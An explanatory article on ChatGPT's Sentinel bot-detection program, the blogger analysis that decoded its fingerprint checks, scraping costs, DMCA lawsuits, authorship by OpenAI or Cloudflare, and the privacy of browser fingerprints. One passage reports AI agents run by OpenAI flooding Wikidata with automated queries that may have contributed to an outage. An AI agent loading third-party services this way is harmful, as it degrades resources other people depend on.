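According to Buchodi's title, ChatGPT won't let people type until the check is done. That claim led to the longest technical argument under MyNameIsNickT's comment. vlovich123 understood why sending a message might have to wait for the check, but not why typing should, since most people would still be writing when a background check finished. vlovich123 also argued that OpenAI's measurements wouldn't reveal the harm, because they can't show how soon someone would have sent a question if the box had worked immediately.

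The best defence of blocking came from mike_hearn, the programmer who says he worked on Google's equivalent. A program that studies how people type must be running before they start. If people can type before it loads, there is no way to tell whether a message without recorded keystrokes came from a bot or from someone who typed too early. Locking the box until the program is ready means every real person produces a record, so a missing record points to a bot.

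Other readers thought OpenAI could get the same information without locking the text box. The user davidkunz suggested accepting the characters immediately and holding them in memory until the check is complete, while fc417fc802 proposed letting people type but not send until then. When arccy objected that the way someone types is part of the evidence, sbochins replied that the page could record the typing and upload that data later.

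These proposals answer most of Hearn's argument. Some program still has to load before it can record anything, but that wait is short. As electroly pointed out, it also differs from the wait in Buchodi's title, which is for a server's reply after the code has started. Hearn then added that a user must not be able to change a message after the anti-abuse system has examined it. That would justify briefly locking a finished message, but not an empty box. Hearn acknowledged that he hadn't looked at the exact order of events on ChatGPT's page.

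The block they were all arguing about may not happen. Buchodi's post never demonstrates it, and MyNameIsNickT neither confirmed nor denied it. Some evidence suggests that the input box can be slow to respond. A reader called the_gipsy remembered sometimes waiting several seconds before being able to type, though less so recently. In *Issue with Input Box on ChatGPT Using Firefox*, a thread on Mozilla's support site, a user could not type anything in Firefox, although another browser worked.

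None of this identifies the cause. The static copy of the message box does not respond if someone clicks on it before the real editor has loaded, with or without a bot check. Deliberately delaying the check's reply and then trying to type would settle the question, but nobody in the thread reported doing this.

### OpenAI's own bots

The angriest replies to MyNameIsNickT objected to his listing "scraping" as an abuse, because OpenAI trained its models on text it had scraped from other people's websites. One reader, Imnimo, remarked drily that it was interesting to see the company call scraping abuse, and dozens of others made the same point less politely.

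A commenter called nikitaga replied that scraping ChatGPT differs from scraping ordinary web pages, because a finished page costs almost nothing to send and a chatbot's answer is expensive. In nikitaga's view, scraping ChatGPT therefore directly harms OpenAI financially, and the scrapers may be its competitors, while the case against scraping ordinary pages depends on disputed ideas about copyright.

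nikitaga is surely right about any single request, but crawlers, the bots that work through websites page by page, make an enormous number of them. For years razingeden paid about $3 a month to host a site that hadn't changed since 2016, then got a bill for more than $800 and blamed AI scrapers. Another site owner, ori_b, sends out about a terabyte a month from a site for users of an obscure operating system. Its pages are 10 to 30 kilobytes each, so that is roughly 33 million to 100 million page loads a month, far more than the system's few enthusiasts could plausibly account for.

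Some of these costs are avoidable. As miki123211 pointed out, several companies will host a site of static pages for free, however many visitors it gets. razingeden had since moved to such a service, and the bill fell to zero. This doesn't help a site whose server has to look things up or assemble each page, and the owner still has to do the work of moving because of someone else's bots.

Wikipedia's parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, has measured the problem more carefully. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by three of its staff (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), described a sharp rise in demand since the start of 2024, especially for the foundation's 144 million images, videos and other files. According to EMARKETER's *Web crawlers are draining Wikipedia’s resources and infrastructure capacity*, the bandwidth needed to download these files had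 grown by 50%.

Bots also cost Wikimedia more per page than people do. Wikimedia explains in a set of slides that it keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres around the world. People tend to read the same pages at the same time, as when the Church announced Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, so the nearby copies can serve most of their requests. A crawler requests everything, including articles that hardly anyone reads, so more of its requests go to one of the two main data centres.

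As a result, bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of its page views, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). If both figures cover the same visitors, a bot's page view causes roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. So "almost nothing" is too low an estimate even for a site that mostly serves finished articles.

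Smaller institutions have struggled too. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* began with reports in late 2024 that swarms of bots were straining, and sometimes taking down, the online collections of cultural institutions. The load has probably grown since. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, cites data from the firm 51Degrees that show visits by AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year.

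These totals don't separate OpenAI's bots from anyone else's. In the thread under MyNameIsNickT's comment, miki123211 thought the worst offenders were little-known companies hoping to sell the data, and that OpenAI mostly behaved well. But DrinkyBird, who runs a wiki, said the first AI scraper they remembered blocking was OpenAI's, which had got stuck in a loop and was slowing the site down.

Stronger evidence about OpenAI came in October 2026, six months after Buchodi's post. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, AI agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of automated requests and had put hundreds of thousands of queries to the public search service of Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia said this may have contributed to an outage in May, during which half of outside queries timed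 out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. OpenAI runs Sentinel to keep this kind of load off its own machines.

The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair, at least as a criticism of the company, but it doesn't show that the checks are wrong. Site owners troubled by scrapers use similar defences, and seba_dos1 told MyNameIsNickT that the checks were perfectly understandable, because "we use things like Anubis to protect our services from OpenAI" for exactly the same reasons. Even nikitaga advised the owners of overloaded sites to take countermeasures.

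OpenAI also has reason to guard ChatGPT's answers, even when they are cheap to produce, because a competitor can use them to train its own model. Writers and site owners could say the same about the text that OpenAI collected from them. In reply to such complaints, tedsanders pointed out that OpenAI publishes instructions for refusing its crawlers. Another reader, foresterre, thought OpenAI should ask permission first instead of taking material unless the owner objects. ChatGPT users can't opt out of Sentinel, and OpenAI could hardly let them, since bots would opt out too.

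## How far the figures can be trusted

Almost everything the public knows about Sentinel's inner workings comes from one blogger's study of 377 programs. Buchodi describes the method in a few lines. The programs came from the web traffic of 32 people who had agreed to take part. Buchodi worked by hand to make the code of ChatGPT's page readable, then decoded the saved programs offline.

Browsers encrypt what they exchange with ChatGPT's server, so someone had to record the traffic at the participants' end, which required their agreement. Buchodi decoded saved copies offline, so anyone with the same files could repeat the decoding. But working offline ruled out the most informative experiment, which would be to change one property and see whether ChatGPT still answers.

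A single program is enough to prove that ChatGPT sometimes checks a visitor's city, but showing that it checks everyone's city takes a wide sample of people. The number of people, 32, therefore matters more than the number of programs, 377. Each person supplied about 12 programs on average, and the later ones mostly confirm what the first one showed. If one user in ten received a different version of the program, a random group of 32 would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only one user in a hundred received it, the chance would fall to about 28%. Such small trials are plausible, because OpenAI has hundreds of switches for varying its page. The 32 people were also not a random group, since they all let a security blogger record their traffic.

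Some of the figures come from fewer samples. Buchodi used 50 programs to test the explanation of where the keys are, according to Penligent's *ChatGPT and Cloudflare Turnstile*. That is plenty. The wrong key produces nonsense, so getting a program that makes sense largely confirms that the key is right.

The seven detection flags in the proof of work were zero in all 100 samples. If the samples were independent, the flags would be unlikely to catch more than about 3% of similar visitors. The samples probably aren't independent, because they came from only 32 people, some of whom must have supplied more than one. If the puzzle timings also come from 100 samples, the true share of puzzles that browsers solve in under 5 milliseconds could easily be 63% or 81% rather than the reported 72%. The puzzles would take little computation in either case.

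If Buchodi misunderstood one instruction in the program's private language, the mistake would affect all 377 results, and more samples wouldn't protect against it. The names of the properties are hard to get wrong because browsers and web pages use fixed names for them, but it is easier to misread what the program does with each property.

### What the number 55 counts

Buchodi lists the properties in groups, and the groups don't add up to 55.

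| Group | Entries named |
|---|---|
| Graphics | 8 |
| Screen | 8 |
| Hardware | 5 |
| Measured text | 4 |
| Test elements on the page | 8 |
| Storage | 5 |
| Network connection | 5 |
| ChatGPT's own application | 3 |
| **Total** | **46** |

Buchodi does not name the other nine in the post, and may have left them out for brevity or counted in two different ways. They could be more screen measurements or more of ChatGPT's own data, so there are at least three application traces.

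Several of the 46 named entries aren't facts about the user. They include "createElement", the standard command for adding something to a web page, and "setItem", which saves a value in the browser's storage. To measure how wide a sentence is in a certain font, a program has to create an element, put the words in it, choose the font and read off the width. Those steps could add four names to the list but produce only one fact. If all eight entries for test elements are steps of this kind, as the heading suggests, only 38 of the named entries are left.

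Some of the remaining entries largely repeat one another. The network group consists of the visitor's IP address, city, latitude, longitude and region. The last four are estimated from the IP address, so the five entries contain little more than one fact. Likewise, the screen's width and height are good predictors of how much of the screen is free for a browser window.

The count can also be too low. One of the three application entries is ChatGPT's start-up package, and the program may only check whether it exists. But if the program reads the whole package, including the settings of the feature switches, that one entry yields dozens of facts.

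The figure of 55 is best understood as the number of names that Buchodi found in the program. It is a reasonable measure of how elaborate the check is, but not of how much information the check collects about a person. The 55 names, the 36 properties of the Signal Orchestrator and the 25 fields of the proof of work also can't simply be added to give a total of 116 facts that ChatGPT collects, because the lists may overlap and some entries in the first are not facts.

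### Other devices and later versions

The analysis covers ChatGPT's web page, and its results may not apply to the phone and desktop apps, which can use checks that a web page can't. One Hacker News commenter noticed that ChatGPT's Android app uses Play Integrity, a Google service that checks whether an app is running on a genuine device.

On 2 April, four days after publication, Buchodi added a note offering access to mobile telemetry, the data that phones and other mobile devices report automatically. The post doesn't explain how this relates to the 32 participants. If they were among the people whose phones supply the telemetry, the sample would be mostly phones, and figures such as the puzzle times would describe phone processors. If they were separate volunteers with laptops, the note would be irrelevant to the figures. It would also help to know what the participants were told they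 were agreeing to.

The samples are now more than eight months old, and whoever runs the fingerprint program could have changed the list of properties at any time since the post appeared. Companies that fight bots move fast. When a firm called DataForSEO found a cheaper way to collect Google's search results, Google blocked it within five days, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. Cloudflare also updated Turnstile in November.

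In July, Brotzky reported on performance.dev that Sentinel was still running and that the page still used React Router, so the application traces could still have been there to check. But he was studying how OpenAI makes the page fast and did not decode the fingerprint program. His work supports Buchodi's description of the page around the program but does not test the 55 properties.

### Whether anyone has checked

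Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the decoding, even though many programmers read the post. Many of the people with the skills to repeat it work for the companies involved or run bots, and neither group has much reason to publish.

Penligent gives the most careful outside assessment. It rates its confidence in the application checks as "medium to high" because Buchodi describes a specific method that others could follow and the result fits the public documentation for React and Turnstile. These reasons make the account plausible, but a wrong account could also fit the documentation. It would be odd, though, to invent one with so much checkable detail.

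When a researcher reports a security flaw, the company often confirms or disputes it, and a public database records the outcome. As Penligent points out, there is no such record here, because Buchodi described how a defence works and didn't report a flaw in it. Neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare has confirmed the list of properties. The OpenAI employee who replied on Hacker News defended "these checks" without disputing any of the figures, which counts slightly in their favour, though he may not have been free to discuss them.

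Readers did find weak points in the post's explanations, including the doubtful claim about typing. They also questioned the explanation of the network properties, which Buchodi says would be missing or inconsistent for a bot that reached OpenAI's server without going through Cloudflare. One commenter would be very surprised if OpenAI left its server open to direct connections. If the server is closed to them, the check has no such bots to catch. Another commenter suggested that the location data more likely feeds into a score, which might rise when many abusive visitors come from the same city or network. That seems the better explanation. The program reads the data in either case, so only Buchodi's account of the purpose is in doubt.

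Many readers were more bothered by the prose. One called the post "AI slop" that was set up like an exposé but revealed nothing scandalous. Another counted 11 headings in about 1,000 words. A defender argued that people could learn something from the post, whoever or whatever wrote it, unless everyone already knew how ChatGPT uses these checks or the critics could name factual mistakes in it.

If a language model did write the text, it probably didn't invent the 377 programs. But a model asked to make a technical finding interesting may well overstate it, and the weakest claims in the post, such as the title, are the ones a writer would add for drama. A careful human editor might also have caught the missing nine properties. It makes sense to trust the names and counts taken directly from the decoded programs more than the sentences that explain why they matter.

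### The law on reading the program

OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to reverse engineer its services, or help anyone else do so, except where the law overrides the ban. Buchodi's work looks like a breach of these terms, and the 32 participants may have breached them too by handing over their traffic. OpenAI could close an account or sue for breach of contract, though it might struggle to show that the terms bind a visitor who never signed up. A separate clause forbids bypassing the service's protective measures, but Buchodi does not report doing so.

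US copyright law is potentially more serious. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998 with pirated films and software in mind, bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans supplying others with tools or services for doing so. The law counts decrypting a work without the copyright owner's permission as circumvention.

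Copyright normally protects software, and the fingerprint program arrives encrypted, so a literal reading of the ban might cover Buchodi's decoding even though it let no bot through. The obvious defence is that every recipient gets the key with the program, which makes it hard to argue that the encryption "effectively controls access" to it.

The DMCA has exemptions for research, but none fits this case neatly:

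- Encryption researchers may break a measure to study flaws in encryption, but they must first make a good-faith effort to get permission.
- Security researchers may look for flaws in good faith under an exemption that the Library of Congress reviews every three years. Buchodi wasn't obviously looking for a flaw.
- A privacy exemption covers people who identify and disable a hidden feature that collects personal information about their online activity. Buchodi identified such a feature but, as far as the post shows, disabled nothing.

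In the European Union, a lawful user of a program may observe and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't take that right away. But unscrambling the program's code goes further than watching it run. It's also unclear which country's law would apply, because Buchodi writes under a pseudonym. Neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare is known to have taken action over the post.

### Lawsuits over getting past a check

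The current lawsuits involve companies accused of sending bots through a check. The closest parallel to ChatGPT's checks is SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025 to keep bots away from its search results. PPC Land describes it as a silent JavaScript test for unfamiliar visitors.

SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, collects Google's search results automatically and sells them. Google sued it on 19 December 2025 under both parts of section 1201, accusing it of disguising its automated searches as human ones. SerpApi's lawyers replied that the system it was accused of circumventing was called SearchGuard, not "CopyrightGuard". Google sought between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. SerpApi handles so many searches that the total could have far exceeded its revenue of a few million dollars a year.

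On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of Google's claims. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026), she ruled that the DMCA doesn't apply to results pages that contain nothing under copyright, and Google can't bring that claim again. For pages that do contain copyrighted material, such as a licensed photograph in the information panel beside the results, Google had to show that SearchGuard operates with the copyright owner's authority. Google had offered no facts about its licences, but she let it try again.

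The judge rejected some of SerpApi's arguments, finding that Google had adequately alleged circumvention and that a company can sue under section 1201 without owning the copyright. Google lost because of the content behind the check.

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August, dropping its arguments about Shopping and Maps. SerpApi asked the judge to end the case, which by then depended on contracts that *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026) describes as still unseen. The judge dismissed the new complaint on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

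Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that scraping is legal. She found that Google's complaint still lacked necessary facts and said she would dismiss the case for good if Google did not supply them by 30 November. The deadline has passed, but as of early December there was no news of whether Google had met it.

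A judge in New York had meanwhile ruled differently on the same check. Reddit, whose discussions often appear in Google's results, had sued SerpApi and one of its customers, the AI search company Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that the judge largely declined to dismiss the suit.

SerpApi and Perplexity had argued that a check can't control access to a page that any human visitor can read. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a front door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. Silent bot checks, including ChatGPT's, work in much the same way.

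The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Reddit described the terms of its agreement with Google, including a duty to protect Reddit's content from unauthorised access, whereas Google had said little more than that it had licences. Loeb & Loeb note that the New York judge distinguished the California decision on this ground. Neither judge has decided whether SerpApi broke the law. Both were deciding only whether a case could go ahead, and at that stage courts assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

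If OpenAI sued a bot owner under section 1201, it would have to name the copyrighted work that Sentinel protects. It would struggle to name the page, because the browser has already received it by the time the checks run. The bot owner wants ChatGPT's answers, and the US Copyright Office holds that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright. OpenAI's case could therefore be weaker than Google's, except where an answer contains someone else's protected text and the owner of that text has authorised the check. OpenAI could still rely on its terms of use.

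The DMCA may apply more clearly to Buchodi's work than to the bots the checks are meant to stop, because the encrypted program Buchodi read is probably under copyright, while most of the answers a bot would copy probably aren't.

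## Whether the main program is Cloudflare's or OpenAI's

Buchodi's post treats the fingerprint program as Cloudflare's and calls it Turnstile throughout. A commenter on Hacker News objected that Turnstile is not known to contain checks written for a particular website, whereas this program looks for data that only ChatGPT's page has. The commenter also pointed out that the browser returns the result under the name "OpenAI-Sentinel-Turnstile-Token", which begins with "OpenAI". The name also contains "Turnstile", so it is evidence for both views.

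The evidence suggests that OpenAI wrote the main program and that Cloudflare supplies some of the data it reads.

### How Turnstile works

Suppose a small shop wants to keep bots away from its login form. According to Cloudflare's *Get started*, the shop first creates a widget, a small component for its page, and receives two keys. The public key, which identifies the widget, goes in the page, while the secret key stays on the shop's server.

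When a customer opens the login page, the browser fetches a script from challenges.cloudflare.com. Turnstile also needs a frame from that address, and Cloudflare's *Content Security Policy* tells site owners to allow both. The customer may see a checkbox or nothing. Cloudflare's large customers can have its branding removed, so the absence of a logo on ChatGPT's page doesn't show whether the program is Cloudflare's.

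The widget then runs its challenges, which Cloudflare lists as proof of work, "proof of space" (a similar task that uses memory or storage), probes of the browser's features, and tests for browser quirks and human behaviour. These normally start when the widget loads, but Penligent points out that a site can delay them until the visitor is about to submit something. The timing of ChatGPT's checks is therefore compatible with Turnstile.

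If the check succeeds, the browser gets a token of at most 2,048 characters. The shop's server has five minutes to send it to Cloudflare, together with the secret key. Cloudflare then tells the shop whether the token is valid and which site it came from. The shop has to ask because, according to an older version of Cloudflare's documentation, a Cloudflare customer "cannot check the validity of the token on their end".

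A website can therefore check whether a Turnstile token is valid, but it can't learn the width of the visitor's screen from the token.

### The evidence for OpenAI

The token that Buchodi describes contains the collected values themselves, and the browser sends it to ChatGPT's server with the user's message.

Where the browser sends the values is better evidence than the name of the token, because a programmer can call a token anything. The real Turnstile must also collect values before it can issue a ticket, so Buchodi might have observed it partway through. If so, the browser should send the values to Cloudflare and receive a ticket in return, and it would have no reason to attach them to a message for ChatGPT.

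The program also arrives by a different route from Turnstile's script. ChatGPT's server sends it when the page prepares the checks, and Buchodi found the interpreter that runs it in Sentinel's code. Cloudflare warns customers to load Turnstile's script from one exact address, because a copy kept elsewhere will fail after an update. Sentinel has its own address, sentinel.openai.com, which is plainly OpenAI's. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sentinel.openai.com cookie appearing and disappearing without my intervention on chrome*, a user asked why a cookie from that address kept appearing. Another user answered that it was OpenAI's bot protection and proof of work, though this was only that user's opinion.

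The main program also checks fields specific to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's engineers are in a much better position than Cloudflare's to maintain such checks. Cloudflare offers Turnstile to any website, and its documentation describes no option for checking a customer's own application data. Cloudflare could have made a private arrangement with such a large customer, and it wouldn't need a new interpreter, since the interpreter runs whatever instructions it receives. But Cloudflare would have to keep up with every change to ChatGPT's page. If OpenAI renamed the start-up package without warning, a check for the old name could fail every real user.

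Brotzky found that Cloudflare gives the browser a proof-of-work challenge when the page loads, separate from Sentinel's. This is also consistent with the two challenges coming from different companies, since a single company would have less reason to give the same browser both.

### What a frame is allowed to read

Another argument for OpenAI relies on the same-origin policy, a rule built into every browser. Many web pages contain frames from other sites, such as a video player in a news article. The policy stops the player and the article's page from reading each other's contents. Two pages have the same origin only if they share a protocol (such as https), a domain name and a port number. Otherwise they get "very limited access" to each other, according to *Same-origin policy* on MDN, a reference site for web developers.

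In *Same Origin Policy & iframe*, Kosaka demonstrates the rule with a page that reads a secret message from a frame. The browser allows this when the frame comes from the same site as the page, but blocks it when the frame comes from another address.

Turnstile's frame comes from Cloudflare's address, so it can't directly read ChatGPT's application data, which is in the surrounding page. According to Buchodi, the fingerprint program does read that data, so the program can't be running in Turnstile's frame.

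That is right, but it doesn't rule out Cloudflare. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that a page can run scripts fetched from other sites, and these scripts can read the page as freely as the site's own code can. Turnstile adds both a script and a frame to the page. The script could in principle read ChatGPT's data and pass it to the frame, though nothing in Cloudflare's documentation suggests that it does.

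Cloudflare also has a check that runs as part of the customer's page. Cloudflare's *How Challenges work* lists three main ways to test a visitor: a full-page screen, the Turnstile widget, and a script that Cloudflare inserts into the site's pages as they pass through its network. The script is part of the JavaScript Detections feature. According to Cloudflare's *JavaScript Detections*, the browser loads it from the customer's domain, so on ChatGPT it would appear to come from chatgpt.com. The same-origin policy would let it read anything on the page.

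However, JavaScript Detections doesn't behave like the program Buchodi studied:

| | Turnstile | JavaScript Detections | Fingerprint program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser gets it | Cloudflare's address | The customer's own domain | A reply from ChatGPT's server |
| When it runs | When the site chooses | After a page loads, with a new copy within 15 minutes | For each message |
| Where the result goes | A token that Cloudflare validates | A cookie | A token sent with the message |

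Cloudflare inserts the JavaScript Detections script only when a browser requests a whole page, not when an open page exchanges data in the background, as happens when a user sends a ChatGPT message. The script may well run on ChatGPT too, but it would be a separate check.

The frame argument also counts against attributing the program to OpenAI, because Sentinel loads in its own frame. If that frame comes from sentinel.openai.com, it has a different origin from chatgpt.com, so the browser will block its access to the main page, just as it would for Cloudflare's frame. The same-origin policy therefore provides some evidence of where the program runs, but very little of who wrote it.

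### The evidence for Cloudflare

ChatGPT's server labels the program "turnstile". This is the most obvious reason to credit Cloudflare, since a company wouldn't usually name its own program after a supplier's product, and Buchodi understandably took the label at face value. But a turnstile is also an ordinary gate that lets people through one at a time, so OpenAI could have chosen the word to go with "Sentinel". Or OpenAI may have first used Cloudflare's Turnstile for this job and kept the label after replacing it, as programmers often do to avoid changing every reference to the old name. There is no public evidence for either explanation.

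OpenAI seems to use Cloudflare's name loosely, so a Cloudflare label in its system doesn't guarantee that everything under it is Cloudflare's. In the forum thread *ChatGPT keeps a Bot score on you!*, a user posted a record from their logs with a group of entries headed "cf_headers", where "cf" evidently stands for Cloudflare. The group contained the user's city and country, but also two entries whose names began with "oai", for OpenAI.

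The names of the network properties, such as "cfIpCity" and "cfConnectingIp", look more persuasive. Cloudflare is certainly the original source of such data, but it gives the data to the website's server, not to the browser. For example, the visitor's country code is "not visible to visitors" in the site's response, according to Cloudflare's *Configuring IP geolocation*, unless the site writes it into the page.

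OpenAI was putting visitors' IP addresses in ChatGPT pages months before Buchodi's post. In *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, Hakan (2025) found "cfConnectingIp" and "userCountry" in the HTML of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link. Hakan, a cybersecurity reporter, first wondered whether the pages exposed the addresses of the people who had written the conversations. A colleague, Christo Buschek, shared a conversation and opened it twice, once normally and once through a VPN. The address in the page changed, so it belonged to whoever was viewing the page. Hakan also found 145 addresses in more than 8,000 archived copies, all apparently belonging to the Wayback Machine, the archive that had saved them.

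Hakan studied shared conversations, not the page where people type, but it would be odd if OpenAI had built the two completely differently. An OpenAI program would therefore find the same network properties if it inspected OpenAI's own page. The properties show that Cloudflare supplied the data, which nobody disputes, but not that Cloudflare wrote the program that reads it.

ChatGPT also uses Cloudflare's own checks. Penligent cites OpenAI's advice on login problems, in which OpenAI mentions Cloudflare "verification loops" and asks companies' IT departments to let Cloudflare's challenges through. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists five Cloudflare security cookies for chatgpt.com, and separately a security cookie of OpenAI's own. An observer could therefore easily mistake one company's check for the other's, and seeing a Cloudflare checkbox in ChatGPT doesn't show who wrote the fingerprint program.

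OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, which names the companies that handle data for its business customers, gives Cloudflare's purpose as content delivery and web hosting. It doesn't mention bot detection. The omission is weak evidence, since "content delivery" could loosely describe everything Cloudflare does for OpenAI.

### OpenAI's program with Cloudflare's data

The simplest explanation that fits all this is that Cloudflare supplies some of the data and OpenAI collects it. When a user in Leeds opens ChatGPT, the request passes through Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare adds the user's IP address and estimated city, and can add a bot score, before passing the request to OpenAI. OpenAI's server writes some of this information into the page. The fingerprint program later reads it from the page, along with the screen size and the application data, and sends everything back to OpenAI.

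When the browser returns the city to the server that supplied it, the server can compare it with the city that Cloudflare attaches to the new message. If a browser received its page in Leeds and the message arrives from Singapore a second later, that is unusual, though the cause may only be a VPN switching on. The Hacker News reader gruez similarly interpreted the network and application properties as checks on the integrity of the page that don't really identify anyone. That is a sensible guess about their purpose, but an IP address can help to identify a person.

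OpenAI can use Cloudflare's judgement without running Turnstile, because Cloudflare can attach a bot score to each request. The score runs from 1 to 99, and a high score means that Cloudflare thinks the visitor is human. The user who found the record on the forum had scores of 89 and 99 and was alarmed, and the first person to reply mistakenly thought that 89 meant an 89% chance of being a bot. OpenAI could combine the score with Sentinel's results, although the record shows only that OpenAI received it.

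Penligent concluded that Buchodi's evidence does not cleanly separate Cloudflare's logic from OpenAI's, which is true of the post on its own. Hakan's discovery and the forum record make the separation easier, because they show Cloudflare's data in OpenAI's page and records without Turnstile needing to put it there.

### Who can read the values

Buchodi says that one purpose of the scrambling is to stop OpenAI, which runs the website, from reading the raw values without reverse engineering the program. If OpenAI wrote the program, that claim is wrong, because OpenAI would have chosen the keys.

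Even if Cloudflare wrote the program, the claim that it keeps the values from OpenAI would be weak. OpenAI's server sends out the program with its keys and later receives the token. A single blogger worked out how to decode the programs from recorded traffic, and OpenAI has the same material and far more engineers. The real Turnstile can keep the values from a customer much more effectively, because the customer receives only a ticket.

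Cloudflare, like OpenAI, is technically able to read the scrambled values. ChatGPT's traffic passes through Cloudflare's machines, which must be able to read it to insert a script into a page or add a city to a request. Cloudflare could therefore pick out the program and the token and decode them, whoever wrote the program. There is no sign that it does this, and its agreements with OpenAI may forbid it.

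Who wrote the program still affects which policy applies. If the program is Turnstile, then under Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* Cloudflare processes the data on OpenAI's behalf to protect the site, and on its own behalf to improve its bot detection. If the program is OpenAI's, the addendum doesn't cover it and OpenAI's privacy policy applies instead. Users would also have less reason to worry about being recognised on other sites, because Cloudflare's checks run on a huge number of websites, while an OpenAI program collects its 55 properties only where OpenAI installs it.

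### What would settle it

Neither company appears to have said who wrote the main program. Nick, the OpenAI employee who posts as MyNameIsNickT, described the checks as "part of how we protect our first-party products" and didn't mention Cloudflare. He sounds like he is describing his own team's work, but an employee of a company that had bought the checks could say the same. When a reader told him they were glad OpenAI "at least went with CloudFlare", he didn't correct them, but this is weak evidence because he ignored most of the replies.

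Cloudflare published no new blog posts about Turnstile between 27 February, a month before the analysis, and early July. By August, it had stated in its documentation that Turnstile doesn't access users' communications or what they enter on a page. Another Cloudflare copy of the documentation, which is undated, lacks that statement, so it may have been added later. It's unclear whether Cloudflare wrote the statement before or after Buchodi's post, and it doesn't mention ChatGPT or Buchodi. Even if Cloudflare added it in response, that wouldn't show that the program was Turnstile, because the post had damaged Turnstile's reputation either way and Cloudflare would be defending it.

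A short statement from either company would probably settle whose program it is. Without one, outsiders could look for the same interpreter on unrelated websites that use Turnstile. Finding it there would be strong evidence that the program is Cloudflare's, and failing to find it on a large number of them would suggest that it is OpenAI's. They could also check whether ChatGPT's page contacts Cloudflare's Turnstile address when the fingerprint program runs, and how long the token is. A token longer than 2,048 characters can't be a standard Turnstile token, but a shorter one could be either company's.

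OpenAI's server might forward the token to Cloudflare for validation, in which case Buchodi was right after all. This is harder to discover, because a browser cannot record an exchange between the two companies' servers.

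## What the checks reveal about a user, and what the law says

*Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type*, a blog post about Buchodi's analysis, criticises ChatGPT's checks on privacy grounds. Its author accepts that ChatGPT needs protection from bots and admires the application checks as engineering, but objects that the page profiles a person's browser, location and behaviour without clearly telling them. The author calls the scrambling "opacity engineering" because it keeps users from seeing what the page collects.

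The critics have a better case about what the program leaves in the browser and its record of how people type than about screen width, which few people would mind OpenAI knowing.

According to the same post, the fingerprint program saves a value based on the fingerprint in the browser's local storage, where the page can read it again if the user returns a week later. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown what the value is for. It may help the server notice a browser whose properties change between visits when they should stay the same, as happens with some bots. Other websites can't read the value, and clearing the site's data deletes it. OpenAI could also recognise a returning browser with an ordinary cookie, so the stored value adds little to what it can already do.

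The location fields add even less, since the program only sends back what the server put in the page. OpenAI says in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) that it works out a user's general area from the IP address, for security and to give more accurate answers.

The record of keystroke timings is more personal. Typing rhythm is distinctive enough that some banks use it to verify customers' identities, and medical researchers have looked for early signs of Parkinson's disease in it. There is no sign that OpenAI does either, but users can reasonably want to know what else the timings could show.

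A fingerprint could let OpenAI connect a question someone asks while logged out to their account, even if they stayed logged out to keep the two separate. OpenAI's best defence is that users' questions already reveal far more than any fingerprint could, for example when someone asks ChatGPT about a lump, a divorce and a debt in the same week. But that person chose to type those questions, while the logged-out user hasn't chosen to give OpenAI a way to link the question to their account.

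Some of the checks reveal nothing about the person. ChatGPT's page creates the router's record for everyone who opens it, so finding the record doesn't distinguish one user from another. A compulsory login, the obvious alternative to silent checks, would require more of users, because an email address stays the same on every device and after they clear the browser's data. But people know when they have given an email address and can open a separate one for ChatGPT, while few would know how to change their browser fingerprint.

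### Measuring how identifying a fingerprint is

Information theory uses bits to measure how far a fact narrows down who someone is. If a fraction p of browsers have a certain value, learning that a browser has it gives −log2(p) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of browsers it could be. A time zone shared by half of all users gives 1 bit, and a graphics card shared by one in eight gives 3. A value found in only one browser in 1,000 gives about 10, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. Picking out one of ChatGPT's billion or so users takes about 30 bits.

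If the 55 properties were independent and carried one bit each, they would be far more than enough to single out one user, but many of them aren't independent, so their bits can't simply be added. Suppose one user in five has a screen 1,920 pixels wide, and one in five has a screen 1,080 pixels high. If 95% of the people with that width also have that height, learning the height after the width reveals almost nothing. The correct total is the bits from the first fact plus the bits the second adds once the first is known.

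The table applies this to an imaginary user in Leeds, using invented shares and the assumption that screens in Leeds are like those elsewhere.

| Property | Users who share it | Bits on its own | Bits it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen width | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Screen height | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| City | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Region | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **25.9** | **14.7** |

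About 38,000 of ChatGPT's billion users match this description. Simply adding up the third column would imply only about 16. The region adds no information once the city is known, because everyone in Leeds is in the same region.

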